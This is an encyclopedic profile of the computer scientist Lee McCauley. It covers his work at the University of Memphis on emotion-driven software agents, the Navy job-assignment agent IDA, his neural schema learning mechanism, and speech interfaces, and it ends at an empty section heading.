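# Lee McCauley: software agents, robotics and robot ethics at the University of Memphis

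## Who is Lee McCauley, and what does the public record show?

Lee McCauley is a computer scientist who published from the University of Memphis between 1998 and 2008. He first worked with the mathematician and cognitive scientist Stan Franklin on software agents, programs that carry out a job on their own over a long period. He later turned to learning agents, speech interfaces and robots. In 2007 he published on the public's fear of robots and on the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules Isaac Asimov invented to keep fictional robots from harming people.

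For that last project, McCauley emailed a handful of robotics and artificial intelligence researchers to ask how feasible it might be to implement the laws in real machines. He posted five of the replies on *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a page on the University of Memphis website. People outside computer science are most likely to come across his name through that exchange. His question carried some weight because he had by then spent years trying to build machines that choose their own actions.

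### Education and posts

McCauley's only published account of how he started seems to be one paragraph he wrote after Franklin's death for *Academic World of Stan Franklin*, a collection of tributes that Graesser, Kugele and Strain compiled. As a junior at Memphis, around the time Memphis State University became the University of Memphis, he had a personal project to "grow" simulated robots for PCRobots, a two-dimensional robot battle game. He wanted to use genetic programming, which breeds programs by keeping and recombining the ones that do best. He made no progress, and the professor who taught the genetic algorithms class brushed him off, so he went to Franklin. Franklin talked him through the problem and then arranged for him to take a graduate course while still an undergraduate.

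McCauley writes that he had not considered postgraduate study before that. Over the next couple of years he took more graduate courses, joined one of Franklin's research projects as a new master's student, and went on to a PhD under Franklin.

The tribute gives no dates, but the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Stanley Phillip Franklin* lists a "McCauley, Thomas" among Franklin's doctoral students, with a University of Memphis degree in 2002. This is almost certainly the same person, because Lee McCauley's university email address began with "t-mccauley" and Franklin's group lists one of his 1998 papers under "McCauley, T. L." The Genealogy Project's list of Franklin's students doesn't include dissertation titles, and the title of McCauley's remains unconfirmed, as do the years of any earlier degrees. The tribute shows that he enrolled as a master's student, but not that he completed the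 degree.

McCauley and Franklin's *An Architecture for Emotion* (1998), published four years before McCauley's doctorate, lists both men at the Institute for Intelligent Systems. The institute is an interdisciplinary center at the university that studies intelligence in humans, animals, computers and abstract information systems. Franklin founded it in the late 1980s with the psychologist Art Graesser and the philosopher Terry Horgan. Graesser recalls that the three discussed the idea while jogging through a Memphis park. The National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research partly funded the 1998 work.

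By 2002, McCauley's affiliation had changed. His *Neural Schemas* (2002) and *An Embodied Mechanism for Autonomous Action Selection and Dynamic Motivation* (2005) both list the Department of Computer Science under his name. Between the two papers, his office moved from room 373 of Dunn Hall to room 374.

In the email about Asimov's laws, McCauley introduced himself as a researcher at the FedEx Institute of Technology, "currently working in the area of robotics". The FedEx Institute is another research institute at the university, with its own building. Franklin had an office there, and *Current Memphis Members*, the staff list of Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group, places the Institute for Intelligent Systems there too. A computer scientist in Franklin's circle could easily have held all three affiliations at once, so they need not mean three successive jobs.

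McCauley seems to have been a faculty member, but his academic rank is unclear. His web page had a menu entry for classes, and in 2006 he published with four co-authors on teaching programming with Lego robots. Graesser's list of former students, *Ph.D. Students and Post-Docs*, records that Andrew Olney finished a computer science doctorate in 2006 "with Lee McCauley". Olney is probably the one doctoral student whom the Mathematics Genealogy Project credits to McCauley. McCauley's papers give his department but no title, and Graesser's list includes Olney's later rank but not McCauley's.

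The public record of McCauley's work ends in 2008, the year of the last paper in the bibliographies. The Cognitive Computing Research Group now lists "Dr. Lee McCauley" among its past members. The description below the heading must be far older than the heading itself, because its account of his role in one of the group's early projects is written in the future tense. In the tribute to Franklin, McCauley says that his life would have taken a completely different course without him, but mentions no later employer. Renée McCauley, also a computer scientist, is a different person.

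### What McCauley published

Two online bibliographies, RankDBLP's *Lee McCauley* and CSAuthors' *Lee McCauley*, list the same twelve papers from 1998 to 2008. Both omit at least six others: two papers on emotion in software, written with Franklin (1998 and 2004); two on McCauley's own learning agent, the neural schema mechanism (2002 and 2005); a book chapter on problem solving, written with Franklin and Aregahegn Negatu (2006); and the journal article on Asimov, *AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics* (2007).

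Because of those gaps, someone who relied on the bibliographies alone would find McCauley's paper on radio tags in warehouses but miss both the agent he designed himself and the article that came out of his letters to roboticists. The Cognitive Computing Research Group's *Papers* has a fuller list, but it covers only the group's work, not what McCauley did elsewhere.

The eighteen papers fall into fairly clear periods. McCauley's papers from 1998 to 2002 were part of Franklin's program. He co-wrote papers on giving software agents something that functions like emotion, and on IDA, an agent the group designed to assign US Navy sailors to new jobs. Two of Franklin's other doctoral students, Myles Bogner and Arpad Kelemen, each co-wrote a paper with McCauley during these years.

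McCauley is the sole author of the neural schema papers of 2002 and 2005. Between 2004 and 2006, McCauley also wrote a series of more practical papers on getting machines to understand people who don't phrase their commands carefully. One deals with spoken commands to robots, and another presents MIKI, an information kiosk that visitors could talk to. The main co-author on these papers is Sidney D'Mello, who came to Memphis in 2002 to study under Franklin and is now a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder.

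The busiest year was 2007, with four publications. Two concern "conscious" software. One is a group paper on LIDA, which adds learning to IDA, and the other is McCauley's own paper on what such software gains from the "conscious" part. The remaining two are the Asimov article and a symposium paper, *Countering the Frankenstein Complex*, whose title uses Asimov's term for the fear that created beings will turn on their creators. The one paper from 2008, written with D'Mello and two others, is about how the position of a radio tag affects the tracking of goods in a supply chain.

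Franklin co-wrote seven of the eighteen papers and D'Mello five; both co-wrote the LIDA paper. At least four of the eighteen are journal articles. Most of the others appeared at conferences and symposia, which is normal in computer science. Many of these papers are therefore short and describe work that was still under way.

### The ideas behind the agents

Nearly all of the agent papers rely on the same few ideas. The first is the autonomous agent, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of its own goals. *Cognitive Computing Research Group*, a University of Memphis page about Franklin's group, uses similar wording. McCauley and Franklin also require that the agent be able to change its environment in a way that it can then sense, a condition that is important in their designs.

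A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because when it bumps into a chair leg and turns, the turn affects what its sensors pick up next. A program that converts a file from one format to another does not qualify, because it stops when the job is done and its output never comes back to it as input. A system's "own goals" can be built in by a designer, as long as nobody has to give it an order at each step.

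Such an agent must choose what to do next, and McCauley's designs base that choice on activation, a number that measures how strongly a unit in a network is excited. In the neural schema papers, McCauley describes the network as nodes joined by links. A node sends its activation along its links, and each link changes the number before delivering it to the node at the other end. When that node's activation passes a threshold, it starts to send activation of its own.

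As a simplified example, suppose one node stands for the smell of coffee and has an activation of 0.8, and its link to a second node, "someone is in the kitchen", has a strength of 0.5. The link delivers 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A third node, for the clink of cups, has an activation of 0.6 and a link of the same strength, so it delivers 0.3. The kitchen node's activation is now 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If its threshold is 0.6, it becomes active and passes activation to the nodes it is linked to, though neither clue would have been enough alone. Activation also decays, so a node that receives no more of it becomes inactive again.

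In the 1998 design, the units are codelets, small programs that each do one narrow job. McCauley and Franklin borrow an image from John Jackson, who in 1987 extended an older theory of perception so that it could control a whole agent. In this image, the codelets sit in the stands of an arena and watch the playing field. The more the action excites a codelet, the louder it yells, which represents its activation, and a codelet that yells loudly enough goes down to the field and runs. A running codelet excites others through its links, and those links grow stronger or weaker depending on how well the agent is doing, so the order of the agent's actions changes with experience.

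Global workspace theory gives these small processes a way to work together. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in a 1988 book, *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, and later became an outside member of Franklin's group. Baars holds that many small, specialized and mostly unconscious processes do the work of the human mind. Groups of them, which he calls coalitions, compete for entry to a shared workspace. In this theory, consciousness is the broadcast of the winning coalition's message to all the other processes. The broadcast is meant to reach any that can help with a problem or take note of something new.

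A father is reading in an armchair while his small daughter plays in the next room. Part of his mind tracks the noise she makes without his being aware of it. When the noise stops, that fact wins the competition for his attention and goes out to all the other processes in his mind at once. He remembers the scissors on the table, listens for a footstep, gets ready to stand, and forgets the sentence he was halfway through. The process that detected the silence didn't need a list of which others could use the information. This appeals to programmers because they don't have to work out in advance which parts of the system should communicate with each other.

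Baars also compares the mind to a theater, in which attention is a spotlight and whatever it falls on becomes conscious. McCauley points out that the theory has no rule for where the spotlight goes, except that new and surprising things have a better chance of attracting it. A psychologist can leave that question open for a while, but a programmer has to answer it with a formula, and much of what is original in a "conscious" agent is the formula its builder chose.

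When the Memphis group wrote "conscious" in quotation marks, they meant software that implements part of global workspace theory, and they did not claim that the software experiences anything. McCauley wrote in 2002 that it is "neither our intent to suggest nor our belief" that the mechanism has true consciousness, and he repeated the sentence in 2005. In his tribute to Franklin in the collection by Graesser and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers recalls that people asked whether LIDA was conscious, and that Franklin said no.

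The usage was a bit looser at the start. McCauley and Franklin leave out the quotation marks in one heading of the 1998 paper, and they answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether their agent would be aware of its emotions. The "yes" means that records of the agent's past and present emotions are in the part of the system that the spotlight scans. This describes where the data goes, and they also put the word "experiences" in quotation marks.

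## What did McCauley build with Stan Franklin?

At Memphis, Franklin led the Conscious Software Research Group, which later became the Cognitive Computing Research Group. Its members combined mechanisms that other researchers had published into a single agent, on the view that every such design is also a theory of how a mind could work. In their 1998 paper on emotion, McCauley and Franklin thank nine other members of the group by name.

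### A software secretary

McCauley's most distinctive contribution was a design for software emotions. He and Franklin developed it for CMattie, an agent that was meant to send out seminar announcements. CMattie grew out of an earlier program, Virtual Mattie, which took over a clerical worker's task of emailing a university department the next week's seminar schedule.

Seminar organizers wrote to the real Mattie in whatever form they liked and left out anything Mattie would already know. Franklin, Graesser and colleagues went through two years of these messages and identified a small number of types (*Virtual Mattie*, 1996). Codelets in the program were to work out the type of each new message, pick out details such as the speaker and the room, and copy them into a template. The program would answer every message with a summary of what it had understood, invite corrections, and remind organizers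 who had not sent a title.

CMattie had the same job, but with a richer memory, learning, a module for monitoring its own performance, and the global workspace machinery that made it "conscious". The 1996 team was already experimenting with emotions such as guilt over a late announcement and anxiety over a missing speaker. McCauley was not an author of that paper. Two years later, he and Franklin added a general mechanism that would produce emotions and let them shape what the agent learned.

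### How the emotions were meant to work

The mechanism builds on Jackson's arena of yelling codelets, his version of the pandemonium theory that Oliver Selfridge proposed in 1959. When a codelet enters the playing field to run, a maintenance system called the sub-arena links it to every codelet already there. The link from each earlier codelet to the new one is stronger than the link back. If a codelet that reads an organizer's email usually runs before one that updates the schedule, the email codelet will later help to trigger the schedule codelet more than the reverse.

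While codelets share the field, the sub-arena keeps adjusting the links between them. Codelets with strong mutual links can merge into a "concept codelet", which stays on the field longer and has links that fade more slowly. In McCauley and Franklin's example, a high-level codelet sends activation to everything involved in getting lunch. As long as that codelet stays on the field, the agent behaves as if lunch were its goal, although no separate goal module has set that goal.

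How much a link changes, and in which direction, depends on the "gain", a number meant to measure how well the agent is doing. Jackson didn't say how to calculate it, which is a serious omission because an agent that measures its success badly will strengthen the wrong habits. McCauley and Franklin proposed that emotions supply the measure, as they seem to in people.

They replaced the single number with a vector, or ordered list, of four numbers for anger, sadness, happiness and fear. They considered adding disgust and surprise but thought CMattie's work was too narrow to need them. The four values together make up the agent's emotional state. If anger is far above the rest, the agent counts as angry; otherwise it may be in some mixture that has no name. The paper has no formula for turning the four numbers into a change in a link's strength, so a programmer would still have had to invent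 one.

Special emotion codelets set the four values. Each one waits for a particular situation, such as a warning that the computer is about to shut down, and fires when it occurs. The program first adjusts the strength of the reaction with an S-shaped curve. Apart from a constant that scales the exponent, the formula is:

adjusted intensity = 1 / (1 + e^(−vx + x₀))

Here x is the initial intensity, v is +1 for a positive emotion and −1 for a negative one, and x₀ shifts the curve sideways. The result levels off as it approaches 1, which limits how strong an emotion any event can produce. When an event repeats within a short time, x₀ rises and the reaction weakens, which imitates how people get used to things. In an invented example that ignores the scaling constant, a pleasant event with x = 2 and x₀ = 0 gives 0.88, and a repeat that raises x₀ to 1 gives 0.73.

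The formula is harder to interpret for negative emotions. With v = −1 and the same x = 2, it gives 0.12, and a worse event would bring the result even closer to zero. McCauley and Franklin don't explain how a number near zero should represent strong fear.

The codelet then makes a copy of itself that carries the adjusted intensity and the time of creation. The copy keeps adding to its emotion, by an amount that shrinks over time:

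y = a·e^(−b(t − t₀))

In this formula, a is the adjusted intensity, b is the rate of decay, t is the current time and t₀ is the time of creation. With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the copy contributes 0.8 × e^(−1), or about 0.29, after two time steps and about 0.11 after four. Several copies can be active at once, so the agent's fear at any moment combines what is left of several recent frights. If an old copy becomes "conscious" again, the decay restarts from a lower intensity, so a remembered emotion can affect the agent a second time.

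McCauley and Franklin called the resulting learning method "Unsupervised Internal Reinforcement". They claimed two advantages over standard reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a reward after the agent acts. Their agent needs no outside evaluation, and it learns to steer its surroundings toward pleasant states over time instead of reacting to one input after another.

The claim about the judge is only partly right. The judge is now inside the agent, but a designer still sets its standards by writing the conditions that make an emotion codelet fire. The claim about steering is weaker, because Christopher Watkins's 1989 work, which they cite as the classic scheme, already dealt with rewards that arrive many steps after the action that earned them.

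For CMattie, they predicted fear when the operating system announced a shutdown, which might make it drop the message it was reading and save its files. Annoyance after two unanswered reminders might lead it to word the third more sharply. Pleasure at having learned the concept "colloquium" might reinforce that learning. The design was still under construction, and they reported no test results. They also warned that seminar announcements might not be a rich enough subject for complex emotions to develop. Later, when the group was also building IDA, it described CMattie as almost completely coded and a few months away from experiments.

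### IDA and the Navy's job assignments

When a US Navy sailor finishes a tour of duty, the Navy has to find the sailor a new job. At the time, it employed about 280 people, called detailers, to do this. One to four detailers handled each group of sailors with similar jobs and pay grades, usually 500 to 2,500 people. They had to fill the Navy's vacancies, follow about sixty policies and hold down moving costs, while sending sailors where they wanted to go if possible.

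Franklin, Kelemen and McCauley presented an agent for this work in *IDA* (1998). Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003) describes how the finished version, set up for aircraft technicians, handles a typical assignment.

An exchange with IDA usually begins when a sailor emails their name, social security number and pay grade and asks for a new post, perhaps in a particular place. If the sailor's rotation date is well under nine months away and no email has come, IDA writes first. Sailors send only a few dozen kinds of email, so codelets can identify the most likely kind from telltale words and numbers, without analyzing the message's grammar. The result goes into a workspace, where it is used to retrieve related items from memory.

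Attention codelets watch the workspace for situations that need action. When one finds such a situation, it gathers the codelets that carry the relevant information into a coalition, which competes for the "conscious" broadcast. Codelets that can use the winning message respond by activating suitable behaviors, such as a database query. A network that Pattie Maes devised then chooses among the behaviors. They receive activation from the current situation, the agent's built-in drives and one another, and IDA carries out the most active behavior whose preconditions hold, if its activation is above a threshold. IDA repeats this loop many times, even to write a single score into its workspace.

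Once IDA has the sailor's record, it searches the Navy's list of vacancies, discards the jobs that the sailor can't take and scores the rest. It rates each job on several considerations, using a separate function for each, and weights the ratings by importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job scores 0.9 for moving costs, 1.0 for Navy policy and 0.4 for the sailor's preferences, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The job's fitness is the weighted sum, 0.27 + 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.85.

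IDA checks whether the sailor can reach a job in time, starting with the fittest job. It picks a departure date, adds leave, travel and any training, and calculates when the sailor would arrive. If the arrival date falls inside the job's time window, the "gap" is zero, and each month outside the window adds one. When the gap is too large, IDA tries another departure date, and after several failures it may drop the job.

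The final choice follows an idea from the psychologist William James, who held that people act on any idea that comes to mind unless an objection or a rival idea turns up. In IDA, one codelet proposes a job through the "conscious" broadcast, and a timekeeper codelet starts a timer. Codelets weigh factors differently, so one that puts most weight on low moving costs may propose a job that another opposes. If time runs out without an objection or a rival proposal, the timekeeper marks the job as one to offer. Each repeated proposal has less activation than the last, and the timekeeper shortens the wait, to stop two codelets from proposing the same two jobs forever.

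IDA then writes the email with the offer. The sailor can accept, ask for a different job or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies. If the sailor never agrees to a job, IDA assigns one anyway, which the Navy wanted to keep rare.

### How well did IDA work?

Franklin's *IDA, a Software Agent Cognitive System* (2003) opens with a negotiation of about a dozen emails. A sailor who wants to stay near San Diego asks for a job at a Marine base. IDA refuses because the sailor is due for sea duty, but agrees to wait two weeks for a new list, and the sailor ends up on a ship based in San Diego. The story must be an illustration or a test, because Franklin wrote in a case study published the same year that there were no exchanges to report between IDA and sailors actually looking for a post. Human detailers had played the sailors.

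The detailers were apparently impressed. Franklin reports that those who watched IDA at work typically nodded and said, "Yes, that's how I do it." Their approval carries some weight because they knew the job and could have spotted an absurd offer. Franklin and Ramamurthy, in *Motivations, Values and Emotions* (2006), add that IDA had been tested "to the satisfaction of the U.S. Navy". But none of these accounts gives the number of test cases, or how often IDA chose the job that a detailer would have chosen. They show that IDA ran and could produce plausible assignments, but not how reliable it would have been with thousands of real sailors.

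IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders. It had roughly a hundred thousand lines of code and needed the most powerful processor then generally available. Franklin thought the same technology could take over the work of travel agents, loan officers and customer service staff, once someone had supplied the knowledge for each job.

Franklin was less definite about whether such a program might be sentient. In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, a short abstract, he wrote that IDA had no self, though he believed his group could add one. He then asked how anyone would support or deny the claim that it was truly conscious, but did not answer the question.

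### An agent for every sailor

The original plan was to finish IDA and then adapt it to each of the Navy's job communities. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy decided that it instead wanted a system in which every sailor and every command had their own agent, about 350,000 agents in all.

IDA had to look after both the Navy's interests and the sailor's, as human detailers did. In the new plan, which Franklin outlined in 2003, a sailor would talk to a personal agent in a private online chat room, and that agent would negotiate with agents for the various commands. If it reached a deal, the sailor and the command would both have to approve it. A broker agent would then check the deal against Navy policy and give final approval.

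The designers therefore had to decide how the agents should interact and how much each party, including the humans, could settle alone. Franklin's outline lets a sailor's agent negotiate unsupervised between consultations but not commit the sailor to a job. Yet it lets the broker, which is also software, make the final decision.

Franklin conceded that a system of hundreds of thousands of sophisticated agents "is impossible". He proposed a separate system for each community of 500 to 5,000 sailors with similar skills and pay grades, so a sonar technician's agent would never have to deal with the agents of aircraft mechanics.

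A paper on the redesign appeared at a 2002 workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The contents page of AAAI's *Autonomy, Delegation, and Control* lists its title, "A Large-Scale Multi-Agent System for Navy Personnel Distribution", but no authors. McCauley and Franklin, who published an article in the journal *Connection Science* the same year, probably wrote it.

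By 2003, after a year's work on the new system, the group had something it could demonstrate. The Navy's personnel research laboratory also worked on a web-based multi-agent system for assigning sailors, which may have been a continuation of the same project. *Computational efficiencies for multi agents*, a paper about the laboratory's system, lists scalability as one of its main challenges.

There is no public sign that IDA or a system descended from it went into regular service. Human detailers were still at work two decades later. The research organization CNA (2022) warned that the Navy's new Detailing Marketplace Assignment Policy would place more demands on them, and proposed its own assignment algorithm.

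### McCauley's share

Other members of the group developed most of IDA's working parts. Zhaohua Zhang and colleagues worked on how IDA understood email, Aregahegn Negatu and Franklin on how it chose behaviors, and Arpad Kelemen and colleagues on how it scored jobs. Myles Bogner wrote a doctoral dissertation on the "consciousness" machinery, *Realizing "Consciousness" in Software Agents*. McCauley co-wrote the 1998 paper on IDA's architecture and the 2002 article, but neither credit shows which code, if any, he wrote.

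McCauley's contribution is easiest to identify in the work on emotion. He co-wrote papers on it in 1998, 2000 and 2004. The 2004 paper describes feelings and emotions as main motivators in IDA's architecture and as aids to several kinds of learning. However, the IDA that the detailers saw did not include emotions. In 2006 Franklin and Ramamurthy wrote that the group had designed them but not implemented them, and that implementing them could still raise serious difficulties. The tests of IDA therefore provide no evidence for or against McCauley's idea.

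In the case study, Franklin remarked that nobody would want IDA to send an angry message to a customer. Five years earlier, he and McCauley had included an irritable email among the effects they predicted for CMattie.

The 1998 paper also announced a second, experimental system that would have no explicit drives or goals and would get all its motivation from emotions. That plan resembles the neural schema mechanism, the learning agent McCauley later designed on his own.

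### LIDA

IDA couldn't learn from experience in the way its designers wanted, so they tried to fix this with LIDA, short for "Learning IDA". Franklin and Ramamurthy explain the design with the example of a boy who steps out of a classroom and sees a bully coming down the hall. He recognizes the bully, feels fear, and remembers their last encounter, including the pain. An attention codelet gathers all this into a coalition, which wins the competition and goes out as a "conscious" broadcast. Possible actions that fit the situation become active, and the boy steps back into the classroom. The group suspected that people go through five to ten such cycles a second.

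The agent learns when the broadcast occurs. It strengthens its ability to recognize what has just become "conscious", stores the event in memory and reinforces the action it has just taken. It learns more as emotion rises to a moderate level, but very strong emotion interferes with learning.

LIDA therefore keeps the idea from McCauley and Franklin's 1998 paper that emotion should control learning, but it treats emotion differently. A LIDA agent perceives fear in a situation, just as it perceives the bully, whereas CMattie was to have kept a running total of fear that affected every link on the playing field.

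In the group's 2007 paper on LIDA, McCauley and six co-authors presented it as a model of both global workspace theory and developmental learning. He did not co-write *LIDA* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2014), a four-author journal article that sets out the architecture, but his frequent co-author Sidney D'Mello did.

Work on LIDA went on at least until Franklin's death in 2023. In his Memphis dissertation, *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition* (May 2023), Sean Kugele combined LIDA with neural networks so that an agent could form and use mental images. Franklin supervised the dissertation until his health failed. Kugele tested agents on choosing the best of several slot machines and on mentally rotating shapes. The "D" in LIDA had earlier stood for "distribution", the Navy's word for assigning sailors to their next jobs, but by then it stood for "decision".

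## How did McCauley's own learning agent work, and what came of the robot projects?

The Memphis group had to supply IDA's knowledge of Navy jobs and policies by hand. McCauley's own design, the neural schema mechanism, starts with a few sensors, possible actions and drives, and learns the rest by acting and tracking the results. McCauley compares it to a newborn, who has to learn how its muscles work and which results are worth having. Pleasure and pain are innate, but the child has to discover that other states, neither pleasant nor painful in themselves, make pleasure or pain more likely later.

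McCauley's design extends the schema mechanism, a computer model of the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of how infants learn, which Gary Drescher developed at MIT in the 1980s. Drescher's program learned rules of the form "in this situation, this action has this result". McCauley turned it into a network through which activation spreads, and added a "conscious" broadcast from global workspace theory.

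### How the agent learns what its actions do

The network has four kinds of node. Item nodes describe the state of the world. A sensor can set the activation of a built-in item node anywhere from −1 to 1. The program treats the item as on if its activation is above a threshold, off if below a negative threshold, and unknown in between. Action nodes operate the agent's body. Schema nodes hold the rules, each of which connects a context, one action and a result. Goal nodes supply the motivation.

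An action node can't run unless a schema node triggers it, so an agent that knew no rules couldn't move. McCauley gets around this with "bare" schemas, which have an action but no context or result. The agent at first picks among them at random.

McCauley illustrates an early network with the Wumpus World, a textbook problem in which an agent searches a grid of caves for gold while avoiding pits and a monster. The agent perceives a glitter in the cave that contains the gold. If it has a "grab" action and tries it in one cave after another, the item "holding gold" occasionally turns on. This change draws the program's attention, and the program links the item to the bare "grab" schema and starts collecting statistics on the link. Once the link looks relevant enough, the program copies the schema and gives the copy a result link to "holding gold".

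The new rule amounts to "grabbing gets gold". This is usually false, but a result link means only that the result is more likely with the action than without it. The program then looks for conditions under which the rule works by comparing how often the schema succeeds when another item is on and when it is off. Grabbing works where there is a glitter, so the program makes another copy of the schema and adds a context link, giving "if there is a glitter, grabbing gets gold". The program also tracks each schema's reliability, the probability that its whole result follows when its context holds and the agent takes the action.

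McCauley defines a result link as comparing what happens with and without the action, but his description of the statistics doesn't quite fit that definition. In his example, the link only compares how often the item turns on with how often it turns off. An agent using this method could credit its action with a change that would have happened anyway. The program may have made the full comparison, but neither paper gives the calculation.

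The agent can also create item nodes for facts that none of its sensors detects. In McCauley's example, a person looks back and sees a blue vase. Looking back doesn't usually reveal a vase, but if it did a moment ago, it probably will again, because things tend to stay where they are. The program creates a new item node for whatever condition makes the unusual result reliable, and gradually learns when that condition holds. The agent then has something like the idea "there is a vase behind me" without seeing it.

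### How it chooses an action

Activation flows forward through the network from the items that describe the present, through context links to schemas, and through result links to the items those schemas would change. A second quantity, desirability, flows backward from the goals. If the goal is to hold gold, desirability passes from "holding gold" to the schema for grabbing at a glitter, then to "glitter", then to any schema that leads to a glittering cave. Desirability is stronger nearer the goal, so the agent tends to choose an action one step from the gold over one five steps away.

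Desirability changes how much activation the links let through, rather than adding to a node's activation directly. It also affects which schema the agent chooses. Normally the agent runs the schema with the highest activation among those whose context currently holds. A drive such as hunger sends out some desirability all the time, and more when the need is great, so an agent busy with something else can still take an easy chance to eat.

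In 2002 McCauley called this quantity "resistance", a metaphor from electricity. But he reversed its sign "to decrease confusion", so a goal the agent should seek sent out positive resistance. By 2005 he had renamed it desirability.

To keep activation from growing without limit, McCauley capped the network's total at half the number of nodes. For example, a hypothetical network of 40 nodes would have a cap of 20. If its total activation reached 25, the program would multiply every node's activation by 20/25, or 0.8, so a node at 0.5 would drop to 0.4. McCauley suggested that a lower cap, at a quarter of the number of nodes, might promote "more abstract thinking" because fewer nodes would be highly active, and he hoped these would be more general ones. The scaling itself doesn't favor general nodes, since it reduces every node's activation by the same proportion.

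### How it acquires new goals

The designer sets the desirability of the built-in goals. The agent also adds its own goals. Whenever a new schema has a result that no earlier schema had, the program creates a goal node for that result. At first the agent has no information about whether to seek or avoid the new state.

The agent learns which states to seek or avoid through what McCauley calls delegated desirability. A state's goal node tracks the desirability of the agent's best available option when the state is on and when it is off. The best option is the schema with the highest desirability among those whose context holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best option has a desirability of 0.7 when there is a glitter and 0.2 when there isn't. The difference is +0.5, so the agent comes to seek glitter for its own sake, although its designer only gave it a drive for gold. If a certain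 dead end lowers the best option's desirability from 0.3 to 0.1, the difference is −0.2 and the agent learns to stay away. McCauley writes that delegated desirability is "a function of that difference" but doesn't give the function.

It is sensible to value a state for what it lets the agent do next, much as people value money. With this approach, the designer chooses the agent's drives but not the goals that develop from them. McCauley considered this an advantage because it made the agent more autonomous than one that only finds its own path to a fixed goal.

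### What the "conscious" broadcast adds

To decide what wins the broadcast, McCauley's program gives every node except the action nodes a score, which he calls its slope:

slope = |average change in activation over the last five cycles| + factor × |desirability|

The change in activation measures novelty, and desirability measures importance to the agent's current goals. The factor sets the weight of desirability relative to novelty. With an invented average change of 0.1, a factor of 0.5 and a desirability of 0.6, the score is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The formula ignores the sign of desirability, because an agent should attend to a pit in front of it as well as to gold. A threat with a desirability of −0.6 therefore also scores 0.4.

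The program then combines this score with the "consciousness" the node receives through its links, and rescales the results so the total stays constant. McCauley meant this to give the agent something like a train of thought, which a surprising enough event could still interrupt.

When a group of nodes wins, the program creates or updates the links between them that collect statistics for learning, with a few exceptions such as links from one item to another. Restricting these links to attended nodes saves a great deal of computation. Leonard Foner and Pattie Maes had shown in 1994 that a similar restriction slowed the growth of Drescher's network without much loss of learning.

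The program also broadcasts the winning items to every schema in the network. If a schema's result includes any of those items, its activation rises in proportion to the fraction of its result's items that are in the broadcast. The schema also sets a flag that lets it run even when its context doesn't hold.

Suppose the agent in the caves is seeking gold, but its glitter sensor has failed. The schema for grabbing at a glitter can't normally run, because its context is unknown. But if "holding gold" wins the broadcast, that schema responds, and the agent may grab without sensing a glitter. If it gets the gold, it begins to learn that grabbing can also work in other conditions. This is what McCauley means when he writes that the mechanism can find creative ways to reach a goal with incomplete knowledge.

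The rule could also backfire, because a feared state can win the broadcast, and schemas that would bring it about would then gain activation. Their negative desirability presumably holds them back, but McCauley doesn't discuss this case.

McCauley concedes that in most situations the agent would have run the same schemas in the same order without the broadcast. He expected the broadcast to help when the path to a goal is unclear, or when two separate chains of actions have to come together.

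### What is the evidence that it worked?

In papers from 2002 and 2005, McCauley reports in almost identical words that the mechanism chose appropriate or reasonable actions more often than chance would predict when its knowledge was incomplete, and that it could pursue several goals at once in a way that reduced its own risk. Neither paper gives figures for these claims or describes the task, the number of runs or the standard for a "reasonable" action.

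Beating chance is a weak test of a learning system. It also doesn't show that the "conscious" part helped, because an agent with only the ordinary learning mechanisms might beat chance too. The obvious test is to run the same agent with the broadcast on and off, in situations where McCauley expected it to matter. Without that comparison, his claim that the design shows "clear advantages" of imitating human psychology is too strong.

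McCauley acknowledged that the agent learned more slowly than he had hoped, and perhaps more slowly than agents built on other methods, though he wrote in 2002 that a direct comparison was difficult and that he had not attempted one. The program also slowed down noticeably as its network grew, even though it regularly deleted nodes that had proved wrong or useless. He had not tested its limits, but he thought it unclear whether it could keep up in real time in a larger environment.

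In the 2005 paper, McCauley announced a test on a Khepera, a small wheeled robot common in research laboratories, first in simulation and then on the real machine. He wrote that the robot experiments would test whether the design could cope with larger environments, but noted in the next sentence that a Khepera has too few inputs for the problem to show up. The experiment would instead have tested how well the mechanism handled crude and noisy sensors. No results are publicly known.

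McCauley (2007) returned to the subject in *Demonstrating the Benefit of Computational Consciousness*, a seven-page paper for a symposium on AI and consciousness. It is listed in the same volume as the Memphis group's paper on LIDA (AAAI, 2007). Its title suggests that it supplies the missing evidence, but it is unconfirmed whether McCauley's paper or his dissertation gives figures for the neural schema mechanism.

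### Understanding informal commands

While working on an agent that could learn from scratch, McCauley was also trying to get machines to interpret requests that people phrased in their own words. Speech systems of the time often relied on a fixed grammar, which couldn't handle unexpected wording. In 2004 McCauley proposed to fix this with latent semantic analysis (LSA), a statistical method for comparing the meanings of texts. Graesser had already used it at Memphis to assess what students typed to AutoTutor, a tutoring program.

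LSA counts which words occur in which passages of a large body of text, then compresses the table of counts so that each word becomes a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar passages get similar lists, even if they never occur together. The program measures how similar two lists are by the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, the invented lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of 0. Real lists are usually hundreds of numbers long.

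A speech program can use latent semantic analysis (LSA) to match what a user said to the closest command it knows. Someone who asks "Am I tied up on Friday?" might get the same answer as someone who asks to see Friday's appointments. LSA ignores word order, so it can't by itself distinguish "Move the meeting from Monday to Tuesday" from "Move the meeting from Tuesday to Monday." This matters less when the program only has to choose among a few kinds of command.

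McCauley and his colleagues published two papers on the approach in 2005. One of them, *A Mechanism for Human–Robot Interaction through Informal Voice Commands* (D'Mello, McCauley and Markham, 2005), presented it as a way to talk to robots. But according to *MIKI* (McCauley and D'Mello, 2006), the tests in the two papers involved queries about appointments in Microsoft Outlook's calendar. The test phrases included gibberish, presumably to check that the program would reject it. McCauley and D'Mello call these analyses preliminary and don't repeat the scores, and it is unclear whether any of the tests used a robot.

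### A talking kiosk in the lobby

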